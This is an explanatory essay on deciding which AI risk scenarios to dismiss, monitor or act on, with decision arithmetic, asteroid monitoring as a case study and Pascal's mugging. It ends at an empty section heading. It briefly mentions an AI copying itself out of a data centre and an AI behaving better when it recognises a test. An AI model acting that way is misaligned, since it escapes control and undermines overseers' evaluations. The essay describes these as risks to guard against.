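# Deciding which AI risk scenarios to dismiss and which to keep monitoring

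## Dismiss, monitor or act: the choice and its arithmetic

An AI risk scenario is a described chain of events that ends in serious harm from artificial intelligence. One might begin with a criminal group using a language model to write malware and end with hospitals losing power. Another might begin with an AI system copying itself out of a company's data centre and end in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human oversight in ways people cannot readily stop. Companies, governments and researchers write such scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but they have far more than they could prepare for. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, grew by about 200 categories in December 2025, to more than 1,700 coded risks (*Repository Update*, 2025). Each entry is a category, from which a writer can produce any number of scenarios by changing the attacker, the target or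 the order of the steps.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, warns that trying to eliminate every risk can be counterproductive because it wastes scarce resources and interferes with triage. Triage is the sorting of cases by how much attention each will get. For AI scenarios, this means choosing whether to dismiss, monitor or act, and a little arithmetic shows when each option is right.

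### Three choices and two errors

An organisation can dismiss a scenario, monitor it or act on it. Dismissing it means spending nothing more on safeguards or on tracking the scenario. Monitoring it means paying people to gather evidence on whether it is becoming more likely, while putting off the full cost of safeguards. Acting on it means paying for the safeguards now. Scenario monitoring differs from model monitoring, which means checking what a particular AI system is doing while it runs. A company can monitor its models closely without anyone checking whether a scenario it dismissed two years ago has become more likely.

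An organisation can make two kinds of error. A false dismissal drops a scenario that turns out to be real. A false alarm warns of a scenario that is not real and leads the organisation to spend on safeguards it did not need. It could eliminate false dismissals by acting on every scenario, or false alarms by dismissing every scenario, but neither policy is practical.

People disagree about whether it is worse to prepare too little for AI risks or too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, sets out both sides. One side argues that if very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm and the blame will be obvious, whereas if it arrives in 2050, early preparation will seem to have had few downsides. The other side replies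 that excess caution does real harm that is hard to see: compliance costs favour large firms over small ones, defensive tools never reach users, and research never begins. It adds that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending, since every extra safeguard might prevent some disaster. These objections are a good reason to put numbers on both errors rather than argue about which is worse in general.

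### What "low probability" can mean

The scenario's probability matters most in such a calculation, and people use "low probability" to mean three different things.

An insurer with records on ten million houses can calculate the low probability that one burns down, and roughly how far off that figure might be. For most AI scenarios, there are no past cases to count. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point to this lack of historical data and to the way AI systems are made. Developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of assembling parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how the system might fail.

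A degree of belief fills the gap, meaning somebody's considered judgement expressed as a percentage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which panellists give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise. The researchers caution that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A belief of 1 in 1,000 enters the arithmetic in the same way as a frequency of 1 in 1,000, but new evidence could change it much more. One more house fire hardly changes the insurer's figure, while a single experiment could change a belief with no frequency data behind it tenfold in either direction, which is a reason to look for such an experiment.

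NIST warns that being unable to measure an AI risk does not show that the risk is either high or low, so an unmeasured risk should not be assumed to be small. A detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen does not establish its likelihood either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the structure of each route to catastrophe it analyses, but acknowledges that these scores have no calibrated link to a probability. Estimating a probability requires a separate model and evidence to support it.

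An expert who calls a scenario impossible is relying on an argument, usually one about physics or about how a system works. If the argument holds, the probability is zero or close to it, but a mistake in the argument would leave the probability open. The figure to use is therefore rarely zero, and it depends mostly on how well other people have checked the reasoning.

### Principled triage and the ad hoc kind

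Triage is principled when the organisation sets its rule before looking at the cases, applies it to all of them, writes down its reasons, and names in advance what would make it reopen a dismissal. It is ad hoc when any of these is missing. A company that drops a scenario because a rival has dropped it, or because the safeguards would delay a product, may be right, but nobody can check this or know when the decision is out of date.

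Other industries do set rules in advance. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, with a band in between. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They argue that similar limits would help AI companies spend safety money consistently and make it harder to decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing how much a new product carries. They also warn that a fixed limit gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they would use such limits to inform decisions but not to determine them.

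When organisations dismiss a scenario, they most easily forget the condition for reopening it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revisit any assumption that advanced AI is far off: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A tripwire is a stricter version, in which an observable sign triggers an action, with both fixed in advance. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers because AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change much in response. This is a reason not to rely on a trigger alone, but a condition is still worth writing down, because without one a dismissal never comes up for review.

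### What evidence is worth

An organisation needs a common measure to compare the three choices. The usual one is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $100bn has an expected cost of $1bn.

The value of information is how much a decision's expected outcome improves if some evidence comes in first. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard set out how to calculate it. In an example adapted from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, a punter can stake $1 on a horse to win $1, and thinks the horse has an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers a forecast. Suppose the horse wins 70% of the time when the tipster says it will and 30% of the time when the tipster says it won't, and that the two forecasts are equally likely. The punter will bet only after a favourable forecast, when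 the bet is worth 40 cents on average. That happens half the time, so the forecast is worth 20 cents, and paying 25 cents for it would be a mistake.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. The proof is short. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the decision-maker can still choose the option that looked best beforehand. So for each possible finding, the best choice given that finding does at least as well as the old favourite. Weight the findings by their probabilities, add up, and the informed plan comes out level or ahead:

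Σ P(e) × max EV(a given e) ≥ max EV(a)

Here e ranges over the possible findings and a over the available acts. If no finding would change the choice, the two sides are equal and the evidence is worth nothing.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which Ahmed and Salow spell out. Looking must not use up money or time, or cause the decision-maker to miss other opportunities. It must not alter the events on which the choice depends. The decision-maker must revise beliefs by the standard rule of probability (conditionalization) and choose by expected value. Ahmed and Salow add that Good assumed people always know exactly what they have learnt, and they give an example in which the theorem fails without this assumption. An unmarked clock has a hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can place it only to within one step. For 60 cents, the observer can buy a ticket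 that pays $1 if the position is an even number, or another that pays $1 if it is odd. When the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it lies somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the observer buys the "even" ticket and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so anyone who foresees this should refuse to look.

The clock example rests on a disputed account of perception. Ordinary unreliability doesn't make free evidence worth refusing, since a tipster who is often wrong is still worth hearing for free if the punter knows how often. The rule that free evidence is worth having has other exceptions, for people who dislike variation in outcomes for its own sake and for people whose belief is a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as beliefs about AI often are. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) covers the case of ranges, and the theories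 it prefers permit a person to turn down free evidence but don't require it.

For AI scenarios, the first two conditions cause more trouble than any of this. Monitoring always takes resources, and it can change what is being monitored. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress.

### The three zones

The calculation can include the cost of monitoring, m. Let p be the probability that the scenario is real, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss that safeguards prevent, and c the cost of the safeguards. Monitoring has a probability h of catching a real danger in time, and a probability f of raising a false alarm when there is no danger.

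Dismissal is the baseline, with a value of 0, and the values of monitoring and acting are how much better or worse each is than doing nothing. Dismissal can still be harmful even though its value is 0.

Acting now costs c whatever happens. With probability p the scenario is real and the safeguards save rL. So acting is worth

prL − c

Monitoring has three parts. With probability hp the danger is real and the warning comes in time. The organisation then pays for the safeguards and saves rL, a net gain of rL − c. With probability f(1 − p) there is no danger but the alarm goes off anyway, and the organisation spends c for nothing. And it pays m in every case. A real danger that the monitors miss does the same damage as it would have done under dismissal, so it adds no term. Monitoring is worth

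hp(rL − c) − f(1 − p)c − m

Setting each pair of values equal gives the boundaries. Monitoring overtakes dismissal at

p = (fc + m) / (fc + h(rL − c))

and acting overtakes monitoring at

p = ((1 − f)c − m) / ((1 − f)c + (1 − h)(rL − c))

Dismissing is the best choice below the first boundary, monitoring is best between the two, and acting is best above the second. Without the option to monitor, there would be a single boundary between dismissing and acting, at p = c/(rL).

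Doctors have worked with this scheme for more than forty years. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) found two thresholds that separate withholding treatment, testing first, and treating without a test. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give formulas for tuberculosis that are the same as the two above, with m set to zero, the test's sensitivity in place of h, and its false-positive rate in place of f. Here too, doctors test only between the thresholds because a test is worth doing only if its result could change what they do next.

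People choose a different threshold when they don't use the formula. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh who, when asked directly, said they would start tuberculosis treatment at a probability of 25%, while the calculated threshold was between 2% and 6%. Their estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine the factors into one threshold. It might be an error, or it might reflect a value that the formula leaves out. Many clinicians appear to mind causing a death by needless treatment more than failing to prevent one. In a smaller Rwandan study, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once the researchers included cost and regret. In either case, writing out the calculation lets people see where they disagree and discuss it.

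### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a scenario would cause a loss of $1,000bn, and safeguards costing $2bn would prevent half of it. Monitoring costs $50m, with a 70% chance of catching a real danger in time and a 1% chance of a false alarm. These figures are invented.

Acting is then worth $500bn × p, minus $2bn. Monitoring is worth about $348.6bn × p, minus $70m. The $70m is the monitoring budget plus $20m for the risk of a false alarm. Monitoring is better than dismissal when p is above about 1 in 5,000, and acting is better than monitoring when p is above about 1.3%.

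The table gives the value of each choice relative to dismissal. The last column changes only h, which is set to 0.1 to represent warnings that mostly come too late.

| Probability of the scenario | Act now | Monitor, h = 0.7 | Monitor, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −$1.95bn | −$35m | −$65m |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$1.5bn | +$279m | −$20m |
| 1 in 100 | +$3bn | +$3.42bn | +$428m |
| 1 in 20 | +$23bn | +$17.4bn | +$2.42bn |

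When warnings are timely, the upper end of the monitoring zone is more than sixty times its lower end, so an organisation can decide to monitor a scenario without knowing its precise probability. An estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, for example, is enough. This helps because most of the available figures are degrees of belief.

In this example, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, a real danger sets off the alarm 7 times in 10,000, while a false alarm occurs about 100 times in 10,000, so roughly 14 alarms in 15 are false. The organisation should still pay for safeguards after every alarm, because the probability of danger is then about 6.5%, and safeguards are worth buying at anything above 0.4%. On these numbers, a board would be mistaken to conclude from several false alarms that its monitoring has failed.

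The monitoring zone shrinks sharply when warnings tend to come late. With h at 0.1, it runs from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 230. A scenario at 1 in 1,000, which deserved monitoring before, now deserves dismissal, and one at 1 in 100 now calls for immediate action, because waiting for a warning would probably mean acting too late. If h falls below about 3.5%, the zone disappears and the only options are to act or dismiss, because a useful warning is too unlikely to justify monitoring.

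The other inputs move the boundaries too. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%, with h back at 0.7, moves the point of dismissal from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 780. Cutting the loss to $10bn instead moves it to about 1 in 30. The values of p and m must also cover the same period. If p is the chance of disaster over twenty years and monitoring costs $50m a year, then m is $1bn, and monitoring makes sense only if p is between about 1 in 340 and 1 in 150.

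No single probability threshold for dismissal suits every scenario, because the threshold depends on what the safeguards cost, how much they would save and how good the warning is. Medical thresholds also vary with the circumstances. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for testing HIV patients for possible tuberculosis, which researchers worked out from clinicians' decisions on hypothetical cases. For a hospital patient in stable condition, testing was not worthwhile if the probability of tuberculosis was below 8.2%. For an unstable patient, the threshold was 0.08%. The disease and the test were the same, but the threshold was about a hundred times lower for the unstable patient because a missed case would do much more harm.

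Saeri and colleagues asked the expert panel how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. The average answer was above 5% for every kind, even assuming that organisations adopt pragmatic mitigations. By the same arithmetic as before, with a loss of $100bn and the example's other invented figures unchanged, dismissal is right only below about 1 in 480, and acting becomes right at about 12%. All 24 kinds are therefore far above the threshold for dismissal, and "dangerous capabilities", which the panel put at 21.5% if organisations carry on as they are, would call for action now. An organisation that accepts these estimates can shorten its list only by looking at particular scenarios within each kind, where the probabilities are smaller, and asking of each one what the safeguards would cost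 and whether a warning would come in time.

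## Asteroid impacts: monitoring a rare danger at low cost

Monitoring has worked best for asteroid impacts. An asteroid a kilometre across could do damage all over the world, but one hits the Earth only once in several hundred thousand years. Until the 1980s few scientists thought the danger worth planning for. By December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). The agency's risk list included 2,221 of them, about 5%, because their chance of hitting the Earth was not quite zero.

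### From fringe worry to funded search

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of clay, about 66 million years old, that contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in asteroids. Many geologists doubted the idea until researchers identified a crater of the right age in Mexico about a decade later. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over several days. Some left dark marks as wide as the Earth.

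Politicians responded by setting targets. In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km within ten years. In 2005 Congress added the goal of finding 90% of those over 140 m by 2020. Each goal specifies a size and a percentage, so anyone can check progress.

NASA met its goal for near-Earth asteroids over 1 km a few years late and missed its goal for those over 140 m. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over 1 km, with about 50 left to find, so that search is about 95% complete. It lists 11,373 known asteroids over 140 m, with about 14,000 left to find, so that search is about 45% complete. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share found in this second group at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026).

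NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows $296.7m for planetary defence in 2024 and a request for $304.2m for 2026. Most of this pays for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch in September 2027 at the earliest. The rest of the programme costs about $40m a year. Congress gave the telescope $300m for 2026, more than the $266.3m requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. From 2028, NASA plans to cut the whole planetary defence budget to between $74m and $84m a year.

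A rough calculation shows why the search for the largest asteroids was a bargain. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), a paper on global catastrophic risks, assumes that an asteroid of 1 km or more hits Earth once every 300,000 years, which is a 1 in 3,000 chance per century. A century is a sensible period because astronomers can usually predict a well-observed asteroid's path about that far ahead. A search costing $40m a year for 25 years would cost $1bn in total. Assuming a warning would let people prevent all the damage, the search would pay for itself if an impact would otherwise cause $3,000bn of damage. That is about 3% of annual world output, and far less than the cost of an impact that ruined harvests worldwide.

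Another $1bn spent on the same search would be harder to justify. Astronomers have found 95% of the large asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit. The remaining chance of an impact is about 1 in 60,000 per century, so the spending would break even only if an impact caused a loss of $60,000bn. The present budget is easier to justify as a search for medium-sized asteroids. NASA's *Torino Scale*, a guide to how astronomers rate impact threats, puts the frequency of impacts that devastate a region at once every 10,000 to 100,000 years. If a little over half of the asteroids big enough to do this are still missing, the chance that one of them hits is between 1 in 180 and 1 in 1,800 per century. Ten years of spending at $300m a year would then break even at a loss of between about $540bn and $5,400bn. Most impacts would cost less than that, because most of the Earth's surface is sea or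 thinly populated land. The case for this search is therefore more finely balanced, and it depends on how much governments will pay to save lives.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers use the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, to decide which objects on a risk list deserve attention. They measure an asteroid's position on several nights and work out every orbit that fits the measurements. The probability of impact is the share of those orbits that end in a collision, with likelier orbits counting for more. They estimate the asteroid's size from its brightness, which gives a rough idea of the damage it could do. Probability and damage together determine a level from 0 to 10, and most levels come with a response.

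| Level | Chance and damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively no chance, or an object too small to matter | None |
| 1 | Collision extremely unlikely | No public concern; more observations will probably bring it to 0 |
| 2 | Fairly close pass, collision very unlikely | Attention from astronomers only |
| 3 | At least 1%, local destruction | Attention from astronomers, and from the public and officials if under a decade away |
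| 4 | At least 1%, regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain, regional devastation | Urgent observation; perhaps government planning if under a decade away |
| 6 | Serious but uncertain, global catastrophe | Urgent observation; perhaps government planning if under three decades away |
| 7 | Very close pass this century by a large object, global catastrophe possible | International planning |
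| 8–10 | Certain collision, with local, regional or global damage | None specified |

An asteroid's level doesn't depend on how soon the impact might happen, but the response does. A small asteroid with a 2% chance of impact is at level 3 whether the possible impact is five years away or forty, but officials need to pay attention only if it is five years away.

The Torino scale also keeps the cost of false alarms low. In the earlier formula for the value of monitoring, a false alarm costs c, the full price of the safeguards. On the Torino scale, an alarm at level 3 or 4 leads only to more telescope time and some official attention, and governments don't start planning until level 5. As of early 2025, when the American radio station WOKV reported on the scale, no object had ever been rated above level 4. So f, the chance of buying unneeded safeguards, has been close to zero, although astronomers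 raise minor alarms several times a year.

Those alarms can still reduce the public's trust in astronomers. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers toned down the scale's wording after five years of often controversial warnings. Rayl (2005) reported that Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, wanted the new version to stress that further tracking nearly always lowers an object's rating to level 0.

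When an asteroid's probability of hitting Earth exceeds 1%, NASA and its partners in the International Asteroid Warning Network formally notify other US agencies, the UN's space office and an international group that plans space missions.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An asteroid called 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% tripwire in January 2025. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey telescope in Chile first recorded it on 27 December 2024. The discovery was announced within twelve hours, and soon afterwards all three centres that calculate impact risks found a possible collision on 22 December 2032. By the end of 2024 the asteroid was at level 1.

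Astronomers thought the asteroid was between 40 m and 90 m wide. At 40 m it could shatter windows across a city, and at 90 m it could bring down houses. In late January the probability of impact passed 1% and the asteroid reached level 3, the first to do so since Apophis in 2004. The warning network issued its first ever notification on 29 January. By then the asteroid was moving away and fading, so only larger telescopes could follow it, and a bright moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February.

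The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). New data lowered it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. By 25 February, two months after the alarm began, ESA's estimate was 0.001% and the asteroid was back at level 0 on the Torino scale (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025).

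The asteroid might still have hit the Moon, with a probability that rose from 0.8% to 1.7% during the same week in February and to about 4% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in May 2025. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an impact would release energy equal to 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and leave a crater about 1 km wide. Debris could have endangered satellites. Telescopes on the ground would not see the asteroid again until 2028, but de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb could. Three groups within the team measured its position separately, and their results agreed. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and it will not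 hit the Earth in the next hundred years either.

The monitoring worked, but a real threat might have been harder to handle. NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit, which showed that deflection can work in principle, but no spacecraft is ready to do it. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that experts thought even eight years was too little time to prepare a mission against 2024 YR4. If the asteroid had faded from view before astronomers determined whether it would hit, they would have had to wait until 2028 to observe it again, with four years left. A warning that comes too late for deflection may still leave time to evacuate people, though evacuation would not protect buildings.

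Smaller objects fade sooner. De Wit and colleagues calculated that a 10 m asteroid on the same orbit would have become too faint for ground telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of impact was still above 1%. Asteroids from the direction of the Sun are even harder to see. The one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 came from that direction, and nobody detected it beforehand. Jones (2026) reports in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* that China plans to use spacecraft to watch this blind spot.

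### Why the probability rises before it collapses

ESA describes the rise and fall of 2024 YR4's impact probability as a well-understood pattern. Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and new observations rule out half of its possible paths. If the paths that hit the Earth are all in that half, the probability falls to zero. If they are all in the remaining half, it doubles to 2%, because the same paths are now a larger share of the total. When an asteroid is going to miss by a modest distance, the probability can double several times before better data rule out an impact.

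The asteroid's possible impact with the Moon is a real example of this. De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's expected position in 2032 along a line, and it would hit the Moon if it fell within a certain 2,630 km stretch of that line. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate was 8,500 km from the near end of that stretch, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 23,000 km. Assuming a bell curve, the probability of impact was 4.2%. The other rows in the table are hypothetical and change only the uncertainty, keeping the same best estimate.

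| Standard deviation | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km (actual) | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

The probability of impact rises more than sixfold and then falls almost to zero, although the best estimate never moves closer to the Moon. The new data moved the estimate further away and cut the standard deviation to 720 km, which ruled out an impact.

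If an asteroid's estimated impact probability is accurate, it is already the average of what tomorrow's estimate might be, so a rise from 1% to 2.3% to 3.1% is no reason to expect another. It also follows that at most one in three of the asteroids that reach 1% will ever reach 3%. But it is a mistake to ignore a 3% warning because all the earlier ones came to nothing, since about 97 in 100 such warnings should. The sensible response to an early alarm is usually to pay for more observations, as long as the answer will come while there is still time to act on it.

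### Pricing the information

Barrett asks how much a funder should pay for research before choosing how to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The usual calculation needs a price for the catastrophe itself, and published figures for that run from $10bn to infinity. Barrett instead compares measures by how far each one lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. The value of research is then the most a funder could add to the cost of the better-informed choice before it became no more cost-effective than the original one:

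value of research = average of (C₁ × R₂ / R₁ − C₂)

C₁ and R₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the measure that looks best before the research, and C₂ and R₂ are those of the measure that looks best afterwards. If both measures cost $10bn and the second reduces the risk 1.5 times as much as the first, the research is worth $5bn.

In Barrett's example, thirty years of asteroid tracking and deflection cost $7.5bn and remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids. The other measure, a year's food for everyone on Earth, costs $1,800bn and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from any catastrophe in the model. The model covers visible asteroids that nobody has found yet, with a probability of about 1 in 2 million a year, and dark comets, which are hard to see and might be many times more dangerous. One version adds nuclear war, with a most likely probability of 1 in 10,000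 a year. A computer then draws 10,000 combinations of values from these ranges.

Perfect information is worth $400m with impacts alone and $2bn with nuclear war included. With impacts alone, tracking is the better measure in 99.9% of cases, so research would hardly ever change the choice. Research is still worth something because the rare change would mean spending $1,800bn instead of $7.5bn. With nuclear war included, food is better in 80% of cases and tracking in 20%, so the funder has much more to learn.

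Both sums are upper limits, since no real research removes all uncertainty. Barrett presents the model as an illustration, and it leaves out the use of food stocks in a pandemic and later survey results, which have often lowered the estimated risk. Still, $400m is little more than NASA now spends on planetary defence in a year.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Asteroid monitoring is cheap and informative partly because an asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching. Many AI scenarios, however, involve people or systems that can react to monitoring. Criminals who learn which signs a company looks for can avoid them, and an AI system that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than outside it. Both reactions lower h, the chance of catching a real danger in time. If the company responds by treating weaker signs as alarms, it raises f, the chance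 of a false alarm.

The evidence about AI risks is also less direct. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's position until they know whether it will hit the Earth, but a test that shows a model could help with a cyberattack doesn't show that anyone will use it for one. An AI alarm can therefore stay unresolved for years, and an organisation that can't wait will buy safeguards it may not need, which raises f too. The cost of monitoring, m, is also less likely to fall with time, because evidence about one AI model may not apply to the next, whereas astronomers rarely need to find the same large asteroid twice.

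Warning time matters even more. Apophis briefly seemed to have an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth, but the possible impact was 25 years away. A company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, while better security or a new law may take years. Even a clear sign adds almost nothing to h if it appears only a few weeks before the harm.

The last gap concerns p, the probability of the catastrophe. Barrett treats the frequency of large impacts, estimated from craters and telescope counts, as uncertain by a factor of about two. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* lists forecasts of human extinction from AI over the same period, in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, give 0.03% and experts in the field give 1.1%, almost 40 times as high.

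That disagreement matters much less when warnings are timely. With the invented costs from the earlier worked example and h at 0.7, monitoring is the best choice under either forecast. With h at 0.1, the best choice is to dismiss the scenario under the superforecasters' forecast and to act at once under the experts' forecast.

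## Pascal's mugging: may a very small probability count as zero?

Expected value gives sensible answers about asteroids because the chance of an impact and the damage it could do are both limited, but it gives strange answers when the stakes have no limit, because any probability above zero can then outweigh everything else. Philosophers call a thought experiment about this problem Pascal's mugging, and some of them would solve it by treating very small probabilities as zero. An organisation that did the same could dismiss many AI scenarios, so it matters whether the rule is sound.

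### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, which is far smaller, is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers tall. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that the threat is real were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an unimaginably large number of expected deaths, so paying the five dollars seems worthwhile.

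The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal refuses, because the more money the man promises, the less likely he is to have it. So the mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for it:

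10¹⁸ days × 1/10¹⁶ = 100 days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over his wallet. The mugger asked for the probability before naming the prize, so he could have named a prize large enough to make up for any probability except zero.

Pascal's early refusals suggest a defence. If doubling a promise always at least halved the chance that the mugger would keep it, larger promises would never be worth more. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can rely on this. Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities, favours hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Because a short program can describe a gigantic number, the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Penalising hypotheses that need enormous amounts of computation would fix this, but it would also favour the idea that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop,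 since those take less computation than real galaxies. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to follow the arithmetic would pay the mugger, even though a person would laugh at the offer.

Pascal's mugging can arise without magic. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) describes a stranger who demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he doesn't get it. If there is a one in a billion chance that he can and will carry out the threat, and the war would kill several billion people, then keeping the wallet leads to several deaths on average.

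At Pascal's odds, however, the same threat would hardly matter. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life. A government willing to spend $10m to save one life should pay up to about $8 to remove the threat. An analyst using expected value can therefore dismiss extremely improbable scenarios without a special rule, provided the loss has a ceiling. The difficult cases are losses with no ceiling, such as all the lives that might ever exist, and probabilities that are small but not as small as Pascal's.

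### Thresholds, from Buffon to the regulators

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which people ignore a risk, however great the possible harm. In a letter of 1714, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, according to *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. According to mortality tables, this was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, and Buffon observed that such men do not worry about it.

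The modern defences depend on what we can reasonably ask of a decision-maker. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no practical activity demands infinite precision. Just as an engineer makes a part to within a certain tolerance, a decision-maker may ignore outcomes below some probability, which can vary between decisions. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that in cases like the mugging, people who maximise expected value will very probably become poor and gain nothing, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, which is sometimes a good reason to round it down to zero. This last defence suits AI scenarios best, since nobody can tell a 1 in a billion scenario from a 1 in a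 trillion one. But being unable to tell them apart is also compatible with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which would be harder to justify rounding to zero.

In the simplest version of the rule, the decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of an act and removes any whose probability is below the threshold. They then scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the expected value as usual.

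American regulators have used risk thresholds for decades. *Why De Minimis?*, by the law professor Matthew Adler (2007), lists many of them. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if it added less than one in a million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer. The Food and Drug Administration used the same figure for some food additives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, or 1 in 2 million a year. Over a 70-year life, that is about 1 in 29,000, some 35 times the waste-site figure. Engineers designed many levees for the worst flood in 100 years and ignored larger floods, which have a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

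Adler argues that a perfectly rational regulator would have no use for any of these thresholds. Let P be the probability of some outcome, such as a cancer death. The expected value of a policy is then

P × (value if it happens) + (1 − P) × (value if it doesn't)

The first term matters less as P shrinks, but nothing special happens at one in a million. The only justifications for a threshold are that regulators have limited time or that they can't be trusted to follow subtler rules. Adler accepts the first but notes that nobody has worked out which thresholds save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause. He is more doubtful about the second, because outsiders can rarely check whether a regulator has estimated a probability correctly. The same doubt applies to AI companies, which would have to produce the estimates that determine whether they may ignore a danger.

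### Splitting one danger into many

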